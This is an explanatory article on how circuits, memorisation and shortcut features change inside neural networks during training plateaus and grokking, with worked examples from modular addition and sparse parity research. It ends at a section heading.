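# How Circuits and Shortcut Features Change During a Neural Network's Training Plateau

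## What a training plateau is and how to look inside a network during one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. At each step of training, a program runs the network on examples with known answers, computes how wrong the outputs are, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. The error on these examples is called the training loss, and its curve over time is the usual measure of progress. A training plateau is a stretch in which the training loss barely changes. Some plateaus last for thousands of steps and end in a sudden improvement, which raises the question of what, if anything, was happening inside the network during the plateau.

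A classification network gives each class a score and answers with the highest-scoring class. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, also depends on the network's confidence. It is computed by converting the scores into probabilities, taking the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, and averaging over the training examples. A network that spreads its probability evenly over p classes has a loss of log p, which is 0.69 for two classes and 4.57 for 97. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of a wrong class, and the answer is correct whenever the margin is positive, however small. A network that classifies every training example correctly can therefore still have a cross-entropy anywhere between zero and log p, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. Training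 can keep lowering the loss by widening the margins long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

Wider margins usually require larger weights, but many training set-ups also push weights to be smaller. Weight decay, for example, shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With a learning rate (which scales the size of each step) of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, common values in this field, each step multiplies every weight by 0.999, so a weight that received no other updates would halve in about 700 steps. The loss can level off at a positive value where this shrinkage balances the pull of the cross-entropy towards larger scores.

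A network can reach low training loss and high training accuracy either by memorizing the training answers or by computing a rule. To tell which it has done, researchers measure held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training.

### Plateaus before and after fitting

In a plateau before fitting, a network gets stuck at a high loss before it can do the task even on its training data. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, produced one by training a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. The loss stayed high and then dropped abruptly. They used a fresh batch of 256 random sequences at every step, so memorising answers would not have helped, and the losses on training and unseen data were practically the same. They did not use weight decay.

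A plateau after fitting begins once the network classifies its training data correctly. Its performance on unseen data can still change after that. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect that made these plateaus well known. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights (not counting those that encode the symbols) on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to zero after 96. The network received half of all possible equations, with an arbitrary symbol for each number, and had to fill in the rest. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations barely moved until about step 100,000 and took nearly 1,000,000 steps to catch up.

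Grokking is when a network begins to perform well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. Its onset is the first training step at which held-out accuracy passes a stated threshold, often 95%. In the work that named it, the delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. In a related task, when 25–30% of the equations were available for training, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rose closer together in time.

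The role of weight decay is less settled than later accounts sometimes suggest. Power and colleagues ran the division experiment without it to show how late the improvement can come. In their other experiments, weight decay helped generalisation most, more than halving the number of examples needed compared with most alternatives. By contrast, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no grokking in its modular-addition networks without weight decay or a similar restraint on the weights.

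Grokking may also not be typical of neural networks. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out that grokking is loosely defined, that it appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets, and that the jump looks more dramatic in plots of accuracy than in plots of loss.

During most of language-model training, the total loss falls smoothly without a plateau, but this smooth average can be the sum of many abrupt gains at different times. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such gains by splitting each change in the loss by example and by direction in weight space, then grouping examples whose curves bent at the same time. They tested this on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves,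 the groups matched the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a 1. At most 51% of the examples in any of these groups involved a carry, compared with 97% in one group when they also split the loss by direction.

In the same experiment, the average loss levelled off at about step 1,000. Among the groups from the finer split, 35.5% had their sharpest bend after that point, compared with none of the groups from the ordinary curves. These figures show when the sharpest bends occurred but give little indication of their size, since even a gentle curve has a sharpest bend somewhere.

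### Why a flat loss permits internal change

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measure flatness by dividing the highest training loss in a window by the lowest and subtracting one. If the result is at most 0.1, the window is a 10% plateau. In their main experiment, the variation stayed below 8% over 7,500 steps. This measure excludes some windows that look flat on an ordinary plot, such as one where the loss falls a hundredfold from 0.001 to 0.00001.

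A network can change even while its loss stays perfectly constant, as a two-class task illustrates. With two classes, the probability of the correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin, so the loss on one example is log(1 + e^−m). This loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5.

Suppose the margin on every training example is 5. A memorising part of the network, which stores individual training answers, contributes 4, and a general part, which computes the rule, contributes 1. Over time, the memorising part's contribution falls to 1 while the general part's rises to 4. The sum is 5 throughout, so the training loss stays at 0.0067 and training accuracy at 100%.

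On an unseen input, the general part contributes what it did before, but the memorising part has no stored answer and adds noise, up to its own size in either direction. At the start, the margin on an unseen input can therefore lie anywhere from −3 to 5, and many answers are wrong. At the end it lies between 3 and 5, and all answers are right. Answers become reliable only once the general part exceeds the memorising part, which happens here when the general part passes 2.5. If the noise is spread evenly over its range, the numbers are as follows.

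| Memorising part | General part | Training loss | Held-out accuracy | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.0067 | 62.5% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0067 | 83% | 0.30 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0067 | 100% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.0067 | 100% | 0.02 |

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) built a simulation on the same idea in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, with output scores that are a weighted sum of those from a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit. On unseen inputs, their memorising circuit gives a high score to a wrong answer instead of producing noise. In the two-class example, that assumption would make held-out accuracy jump from 0 to 100% when the generalising share overtakes the memorising share, even though both shares change gradually.

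If the training loss is the same before and after the exchange, something else must drive it. Varma and colleagues attribute it to weight decay. When the generalising circuit can produce the same scores from smaller weights, shifting strength to it reduces the total size of the weights without raising the training loss. Weight decay cannot explain Gopalani and Hu's plateau, because their network was trained without it and had no stored answers. That plateau more likely occurs because a partly formed mechanism does little to improve the output until more of it is in place.

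### What each method of looking inside can show

To find out whether real networks do any of this, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different moments in training, and compare them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a finished model is a snapshot of a process and that its behaviour should be explained through that process. They complain that most circuit studies examine one model, often at one checkpoint.

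Researchers in such studies look for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network's internal activity represents, such as the sum of two numbers. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable computation.

The attention pattern is the easiest part of a transformer to read. For each position in a sequence, it shows how heavily the network draws on each position available to it. If the task is to add two neighbouring numbers, a pattern concentrated on those two suggests, but does not prove, that the right circuit is forming. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that attention weights correlate weakly with causal importance.

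A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a network's internal activity to test what information it contains. If a probe can recover the sum of two inputs from a middle layer, the sum is present in that layer. This does not show that the network uses the sum, because a layer can contain information that no later layer uses. A powerful probe may also do the computation itself. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes, along with a comparison probe trained on random labels. The internal coding also drifts during training, so a probe fitted at one checkpoint works less well at another.

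Ablation tests more directly whether the network uses a part. The researcher removes the part, or replaces its output with zero, an average or the value from a different input, and measures the change in performance. If performance drops, the part was necessary. In the reverse test, the researcher keeps the circuit and replaces everything around it. If performance holds up, the circuit is sufficient. Few circuits pass both tests cleanly, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. If ablating a part has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the part is idle, because another part may do the same job.

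An ablation result also applies only to the checkpoint the researcher tested. Ablating a circuit in a finished network can show that the network depends on it, but not whether the circuit's formation caused the earlier improvement. Testing that requires changing the training run, by blocking or speeding up the circuit's formation and checking whether the improvement is also blocked or comes sooner.

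A progress measure is a number computed from a network's internals that tracks how far a mechanism has formed. Nanda and colleagues used ablations to define two such measures for modular addition: the loss when only the general circuit remains, and the loss when that circuit is removed. Designing a progress measure usually requires knowing the finished mechanism, so researchers define it after training and then compute it on saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour is retrospective in this way. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports progress measures on the plateau in modular addition, but no sign of development before generalisation in a second task, based on the Ising model of magnetism. It may be that nothing was developing in the second task, or that researchers had not yet found the right quantity to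 measure.

### Four claims to test

Researchers make four claims about what changes during a plateau: circuits form, circuits dissolve, weight matrices settle into simpler patterns, and the network stops relying on spurious correlations. The first two are separate events because, in the two-part example, the general part could overtake the memorising part by growing while the memorising part stayed intact. Researchers track the simplification of weight matrices with the effective rank, which measures how many directions of a matrix carry substantial strength. For each claim, it matters whether anyone observed the change, whether it happened while the loss was flat, and whether it caused the later improvement. Researchers often present evidence on one of these points as if it covered all three.

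It is easy to confuse a network that stops using a spurious correlation with one that stops using memorised answers. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. If most training photographs of cows show grass, grass is a shortcut feature and the shape of the animal is the core feature. The shortcut works for many training examples and for new photographs from the same source, but it fails on a cow on a beach. A memorised answer depends on details of a single training example and doesn't help with any others. When held-out accuracy rises during grokking, memorisation has lost influence over the network's answers, but a network could reach high held-out accuracy while still relying on grass. Detecting that reliance requires test images that show cows without grass or grass without cows.

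Papers do not always make this distinction. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (2023) uses "memorization" for spurious features that have no correlation with the true label. By the definitions above, these features are details of single examples rather than shortcuts.

Shortcuts and memorisation can also interact. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) compares two versions of a simple classification task in which a shortcut works for most training examples but fails for a minority. When the inputs contained no details unique to individual examples, the model relied on the shortcut at first, could not fit the minority with it, and shifted to the core feature. When the inputs did contain such details, the model used them to memorise the minority. No training errors then remained to move it away from the shortcut, and it failed to generalise.

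## Modular addition: a general circuit grows before held-out accuracy rises

The most closely studied plateau after fitting occurs in modular addition. In this task, a network adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on it, worked out how a finished network computes its answers, and then looked for the same computation in earlier checkpoints. They found that the generalising circuit grew for about 8,000 steps before held-out accuracy jumped. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely in grokking, and they use this experiment as their main example.

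### The training runs

With p = 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and measured held-out accuracy on the rest. The transformer received two numbers and an equals sign and scored each of the 113 possible answers. It represented each input symbol with an embedding, a learned list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads, which carry information between positions, combined the two inputs, and 512 neurons processed the result before the readout.

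The optimiser was AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately from the loss. The learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay was 1. Training ran for 40,000 steps, each using the whole training set. The team analysed one network in detail and repeated the run from four other random starting points. All five networks fitted their training pairs early. Held-out accuracy stayed low for thousands of steps and rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 steps.

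### How the finished network adds

The learned algorithm treats addition as rotation. The embedding stores cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), which place the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. Both values trace waves as a changes, and the whole number k is called a frequency. A full turn of the circle leads back to the start, just as modular addition wraps around at p.

The attention heads and neurons then combine the waves of the two inputs. Writing x and y for the two angles, they compute

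cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

which gives the position of a + b on the circle. These formulas need products of the two inputs. An attention head can supply them because it multiplies the content at a position by an attention weight, and in two of the four heads both factors were waves of the same frequency.

The readout compares that position with every candidate answer c. It gives c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which equals 1 when c is correct and is smaller otherwise. The network does this for several frequencies k at once and adds up each candidate's scores.

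With p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8, so the correct answer is 1. At frequency 1, 3 has an angle of 154.3° and 5 has an angle of 257.1°. These add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the angle of 1. The scores are as follows.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
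| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 0.38 higher than the next-highest answers, 0 and 2. With all three frequencies, it scores 3.5 higher than every other answer, because the waves all peak together only at the correct answer.

The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It could hardly have relied on just one. At frequency 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the scores from these two frequencies gives 2 for the correct answer and 0.008 for the wrong one.

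Several findings support this account of the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 had over 85% of their variation explained by a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. The weights leading from the neurons to the scores lay almost entirely in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Ablating everything except those ten directions halved the loss, while ablating only those directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

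### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Because they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could split the output at any checkpoint. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of waves, to the scores for all pairs of inputs.

The restricted loss is the network's loss after deleting everything from its output except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five frequencies. This isolates the generalising circuit and measures how well the network would answer if nothing else interfered. The restricted loss can therefore fall while the ordinary held-out loss is still high.

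The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting the five frequencies and keeping everything else. Memorised answers follow no regular pattern in a and b, so their waves should be spread over all frequencies, and losing five should raise the loss only slightly. A low excluded loss therefore means that the network can fit its training pairs by memorisation alone, while a rising one means that its correct training answers have come to depend on the generalising circuit.

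### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

These measures divided the main run into three phases.

| Phase | Steps | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During memorisation, the training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting its data without the five frequencies. During circuit formation, the training loss was flat on the plot, and the two measures moved in opposite directions. This is the exchange described earlier with a two-part network.

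Held-out accuracy jumped during cleanup, after the generalising circuit had formed. When the team kept only the five frequencies at checkpoints from the plateau, accuracy was higher than the intact network's. This is causal evidence, for those checkpoints only, that the network already contained a circuit that could generalise and that the rest of the output was masking it.

The sum of the squared weights also fell, smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. The strength of the embedding and output weights, at first spread over many frequencies, became concentrated in a few, mostly during cleanup. Like Varma and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues attribute the loss of the memorised answers to weight decay. They also found that the training loss plateaued at a slightly lower level after generalisation than before it.

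The other four runs went through the same phases. Each network finished memorising by about step 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup took different lengths of time across runs. Each network ended up using three or four frequencies, with a different set in each run.

The evidence does not settle whether the circuit's growth caused the later improvement. The finished network fails without the circuit, so the improvement could not have lasted without it. The closest test to blocking the circuit's formation was training without weight decay, which produced no grokking. The excluded loss did not rise in that run either, which suggests that no generalising circuit formed. These results fit a causal chain from weight decay to the circuit to generalisation. But removing weight decay also removes the pressure that clears away memorised answers, so the test cannot separate the effect of forming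 the circuit from the effect of removing the memorised answers that obscure it.

Among other ways of restraining the network, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced grokking in all three runs at each of two settings, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. According to the paper's text and plots, weaker weight decay delayed grokking. The step counts in the appendix show the opposite (about 3,000 at a decay of 0.3 and 20,000 at 3.0), but they appear to be swapped.

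Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs also had no plateau and generalised immediately. Those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 steps.

### Other group operations

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every combination can be undone. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked whether the same account holds for other groups. Their main example was the 120 ways of reordering five objects, combined by applying one reordering after another. Unlike in addition, the order in which the two are combined matters. Their main network had one hidden layer of neurons and no attention.

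They proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group:

1. The network represents each element as a matrix, chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements.
2. It multiplies the matrices for a and b.
3. For each candidate c, it multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for c and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum is largest when c is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix.

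For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by 2πka/p and the diagonal sum is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the rotation algorithm is a special case.

The main network used two kinds of matrix. One is a single number, 1 or −1, that records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. It appeared after about 250 passes through the training data, but on its own it only cuts the possible answers from 120 to 60. The other is a 4 × 4 matrix, which appeared after about 50,000 passes. The network relied mostly on the 4 × 4 matrices. Removing their products from the neurons raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, while removing the even-or-odd products raised it only to 0.0009.

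Chughtai and colleagues again found memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, but describe the phases as partly overlapping. The restricted loss had begun to fall by the end of circuit formation, and held-out accuracy jumped during cleanup. In another run, held-out performance improved in two jumps because the network learned different matrices at different times. Networks with and without attention learned the general algorithm across seven groups, with four random starts each. The matrices a network used, their number and the order in which it learned them varied from run to run.

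Later work disputes the algorithm for reorderings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues found circuits built on cosets instead, in networks trained under identical conditions. Cosets are equal-sized blocks into which a group divides, as the numbers 0 to 5 divide into {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. If the coset account is right, the matrix products describe patterns in the network's activity but are not the steps it carries out. The ablations would still show that these patterns matter to the network's answers, but the restricted loss would be tracking the growth of a different circuit from the one it was designed for.

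### Clocks, pizzas and other ways to add

Networks can also learn different algorithms for modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and compared ordinary attention with attention fixed at a constant value. With ordinary attention, the network used the rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. With constant attention, a head cannot multiply one input by the other, and the network used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

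The Pizza also starts by placing both numbers on a circle. It then takes the midpoint between them. For a given answer, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, as if identifying a slice of pizza. The neurons do this with absolute values, which are easier for them to compute than products. The resulting score for candidate c is

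|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor weakens it when the two inputs lie nearly opposite each other, since their midpoint is then close to the centre. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the first factor is 0.62 at frequency 1, so the correct answer's lead shrinks from 0.38 to 0.23. Using several frequencies makes up for this, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are closer on another. In the constant-attention network, Zhong and colleagues got 33% accuracy from one circle and 91% from three. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores on a single circle, while the Clock formula explained 75%. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this work checked the neurons' contribution by listing their outputs for every input, and sets out to explain how the neurons produce those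 outputs.

Networks with nearly constant attention learned the Pizza, and those with nearly ordinary attention learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed attention closer to ordinary to learn the Clock. Many networks fell into neither class. Among transformers that reached 100% held-out accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6–12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings.

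This limits how far the original measures apply to other networks. The restricted loss keeps only waves that depend on a + b alone, so in a Pizza network it would discard the part of each score that varies with a − b, even though that part belongs to the generalising circuit. For a network with no circular embeddings, it is unclear in advance which part of the output to keep. Researchers therefore have to identify the algorithm in each kind of network before they can interpret the curves.

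The algorithms may be variants of one method. McCracken and colleagues compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a whole number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks they studied, each frequency arranges the possible answers around a circle in a different order, and each neuron responds to a range of neighbouring answers on its frequency's circle. The ranges for several frequencies have only the correct answer in common. They found this structure in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention, with one to four layers.

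Their theory also explains why a few frequencies are enough, since the number a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, their formula implies that four frequencies drawn at random have at least a 50% chance of giving the correct answer a lead of more than 0.4, out of a top score of 4. Nanda and colleagues found a similar number, three to five, in their five runs.

### Measures chosen with hindsight

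Like most progress measures, the restricted loss is defined in retrospect, because Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies that the finished network uses. One could object that any process seems to progress when it is measured against its own endpoint.

The objection is weaker here than it might seem, because defining the restricted loss from the finished network guarantees that it ends low but does not determine when it falls. If the network had searched at random until it found the solution, the restricted loss would have stayed high until just before held-out accuracy jumped, but it began to fall thousands of steps earlier.

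The objection is stronger when the measures are used for prediction. During a new run, nobody knows which frequencies will matter, and Nanda and colleagues concede that they have no threshold for predicting when held-out accuracy will jump. They offer a version of excluded loss that doesn't require knowing the final frequencies. It removes each of the 56 distinct frequencies in turn and records the largest excluded loss that results. The curves looked broadly similar to those from the original measure. This version still depends on the assumption that the network will compute with waves, which came from analysing a finished network.

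Some measures avoid that step. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses a task whose correct answers form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid, so the rule determines which part of the output counts as general. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that require no analysis of the task, and reports that they reveal hidden progress on modular addition, other group operations and a third task. These measures are harder to interpret because they do not correspond to steps in a known algorithm.

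*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for why the Fourier measures work. It argues that weight decay makes the embeddings more uniform and that the Fourier measures pick this up indirectly. It proposes using the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers instead, which is much simpler to compute. This distance has two problems as evidence of hidden progress. The paper reports that it changes almost exactly in step with the held-out loss, but a measure of hidden progress would have to change before the loss does. The distance is also not divided by the size of the embeddings, so it falls even if weight decay merely shrinks them all.

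### Predicting the circuit from the start of training

More recent theory explains how the circuit develops from the initial weights and the data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer network with 512 neurons trained on addition modulo 23. Each neuron's initial random weights contain a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. Each frequency's growth rate depends on its current strength and on how well the neuron's input and output waves line up at that frequency. Stronger frequencies grow faster, so a small early advantage widens until one frequency dominates the neuron.

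The winner is therefore predictable from the initial weights. This is a good answer to the objection about hindsight, but the proof covers only early training in a simplified network that starts from small weights. The main experiments also used all possible pairs as training data, so there were no held-out pairs on which grokking could appear.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, ask why waves appear. For a fixed a, the correct answer is b shifted by a places round the circle. Shifting a wave moves its peaks but leaves its frequency unchanged, so each frequency can grow separately from the others. They derive this from the statistics of the training data, without assuming the network will use waves.

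In their equations, weight decay also filters out frequencies that start too weak. Each frequency in a neuron has three strengths, two for the inputs and one for the output, and each strength grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. Weight decay shrinks each strength at a rate proportional to its own size. In the simplest case, where all three strengths equal s and the waves are aligned, s changes at the rate Cs² − λs, where C is a constant and λ is the weight decay. The frequency then grows if s starts above λ/C and dies away if s starts below it.

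To test this, Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs and gave a tenth of the training examples random labels. Without weight decay, the network fitted even the random labels and got 0% on held-out pairs. At a decay of 0.0001, it still fitted the random labels but generalised almost perfectly. At 0.0005 it generalised and ignored the random labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. Most neurons shrank towards zero, while a few, each dominated by one frequency, grew as accuracy improved. The experiment supports the account of where the waves come from but adds little to the evidence for a long hidden build-up.

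### Where the phases begin and end

He and colleagues also revise the phases of training. They trained their network on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2, and again found that memorisation came first. But frequencies were already growing and competing inside each neuron during that phase, so the memorising network was a noisy version of the final one. Generalisation then came in two stages. In the first, the dominant frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay pruned the others, and the held-out loss dropped sharply. In the second, from about step 10,000, weight decay became the main force and slowly raised held-out accuracy towards 100%.

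This agrees with the original account that held-out loss drops sharply as competing components are removed, but differs on when the generalising circuit starts to form. In the transformer, the five key frequencies seemed to play no part during memorisation, and the weights shrank while the circuit formed. In the two-layer network, the waves grew from the beginning, and the weights were still growing when held-out loss began to fall. The two experiments differ in architecture, p, data and weight decay, so each description may be right for its own network. Together with the overlap that Chughtai and colleagues found, the experiments suggest that the three phases describe which process is strongest at a given time.

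The two-layer network also shows how held-out accuracy can mislead. It first adds the embeddings of its two inputs, so it gives the same answer to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Once it had memorised one, it got the other right, even if that pair was held out. With 75% of pairs in training, about seven in ten held-out pairs have their reverse in the training set. Only the remaining held-out pairs test whether the network has learned to add, and it failed on those until the later stages.

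In ordinary training the loss always drifts a little, so it is hard to tell whether a circuit can form without a falling loss. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) simulates training after memorisation, using equations that shrink the weights while holding the training loss at exactly zero. The simulated network still developed circular features and began to generalise after about 1,000 steps. The equations only approximate real training, but the simulation shows that pressure towards smaller weights can be enough to build the circuit.

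## Sparse parity: a small subnetwork takes over from a large one

In sparse parity, the answer depends on only a few of the input's coordinates, so a network needs only a few neurons to compute it. This lets researchers count the neurons that produce its answers at each checkpoint. The plateau comes before fitting when the network receives fresh examples at every step, and after fitting when it trains on a small fixed set.

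### The task

Each input is a list of n coordinates, each either 1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, and the network has to learn which ones. For example, with five coordinates, the label might be the product of the second and fourth. It is then 1 when those two coordinates are equal and −1 when they differ, whatever the other three are. The input (1, −1, 1, 1, −1) has a negative label, because its second coordinate is negative and its fourth is positive.

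A partly correct guess is no better than chance. Someone who knows about the second coordinate but not the fourth gets half the answers right, and so does someone who multiplies any other wrong set of coordinates. With 50 coordinates and three hidden ones, there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and only the right one gives an accuracy above 50%.

### Weights on the hidden coordinates grow while the loss is flat

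In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 network designs on this task with fresh random examples at every step. Every design solved the task with 10 to 30 coordinates, two to four of them hidden, in at least 5 of 25 runs at the best of four learning rates. With most designs, loss and accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then improved abruptly.

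Several measurements count against the idea that the weights wander at random until they hit on the hidden set. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, but none of a million runs finished early. The time to success depended mostly on the initial weights and little on which examples came up. Very wide networks, which would work like many random searches at once, were not proportionally faster.

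Barak and colleagues argue instead that each update contains a faint signal about the hidden coordinates. In the five-coordinate example, suppose a single neuron outputs the sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. All five weights start at 1, and training adjusts them to make the output agree more with the label. Averaged over all inputs, the first update raises the weights on the two hidden coordinates by 0.1875 times the learning rate and lowers the other three by 0.0625 times the learning rate. The update therefore starts to separate the hidden coordinates from the others, even though one neuron cannot compute their product.

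The signal weakens quickly as the task grows. With 31 coordinates, four of them hidden, the average push is about 0.0025 on a hidden coordinate and 0.0003 on any other. A single example contributes −1, 0 or 1, so it takes on the order of 100,000 examples for the difference to stand out from the noise.

Barak and colleagues proved that networks with one hidden layer can learn sparse parity this way, but the proof requires an enormous batch of examples at each step. With batches that large, the hidden coordinates emerge after a single step, so the proof does not explain the long plateaus they saw with small batches.

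A second proof covers a specially designed network that does plateau. The network divides the coordinates into k groups with one hidden coordinate in each, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums. The weight on each hidden coordinate grows at a rate equal to the product of the other hidden coordinates' weights. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, each of these weights equals 1/(1 − t) at time t, so it reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99. The network becomes accurate only once these weights outweigh the combined noise from the other coordinates. With 100 coordinates per group, the error stays above 49% for about 70% of the time it takes to reach perfect accuracy. With 10,000 per group, that share rises to about 97%.

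Barak and colleagues tracked the weights directly in ordinary networks. The weights on the hidden coordinates moved steadily during the plateau, and the loss began to fall only once these weights were larger than all the others. The team also proposed measuring progress by the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which does not require knowing the hidden set. This measure rose during the plateau and looked different when the labels were pure noise.

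They did not test whether blocking this growth would prevent the improvement. But in their one-neuron networks, the tracked weights make up almost the whole computation, so it is hard to see what else could have caused the improvement. In wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the power k, the error fell steadily from the start, without a plateau.

### A few neurons take over after fitting

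Barak and colleagues trained networks on fixed sets of examples instead of fresh ones. Large sets produced almost no gap between training and held-out accuracy. Medium-sized sets produced grokking, and very small ones never led to generalisation.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, examined such a case, with 40 coordinates, three of them hidden, and 1,000 training examples. Their network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, and they trained it five times with weight decay. They used the hinge loss, which is zero for any example the network gets right by a margin of at least 1. Once every training example reaches that margin, only weight decay changes the weights, until some margins fall below 1 again.

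To find which neurons mattered at a checkpoint, they deleted hidden neurons in order of incoming weight size, smallest first, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. The remaining neurons form the active subnetwork. During memorisation it was large, or dense. It shrank by orders of magnitude as held-out accuracy jumped from chance to 100%, ending with six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two.

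A simple solution uses eight neurons, each detecting one of the eight possible combinations of three hidden coordinates. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a six-neuron solution and suggest, based only on neuron counts, that the networks use variants of these two. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the networks learned it.

The team then traced the final six or eight neurons back through training. Until slightly before the jump, their weights were on average about as large as those of the other neurons. Their weights then grew rapidly, while those of most other neurons shrank towards zero. At first, these few neurons on their own could not reproduce the full network's predictions on held-out data, but from the jump onwards they did. The remaining neurons became worse at reproducing those predictions after the jump.

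This growth began much later, relative to the jump, than the growth of the generalising circuit in modular addition. But the total size of a neuron's weights is a coarse measure, because it can stay the same while weight shifts from irrelevant coordinates to the hidden ones. Barak and colleagues saw this kind of shift before fitting. Merrill and colleagues believe the growth of the small subnetwork caused the jump, but they did not test this by intervening in training.

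Networks trained on sparse parity do not always grok. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, found no delay between fitting the training data and generalising in any of 15 runs. The weights were also larger at the end of training than when the networks had just fitted the data.

### Why weight decay can favour the generalising circuit

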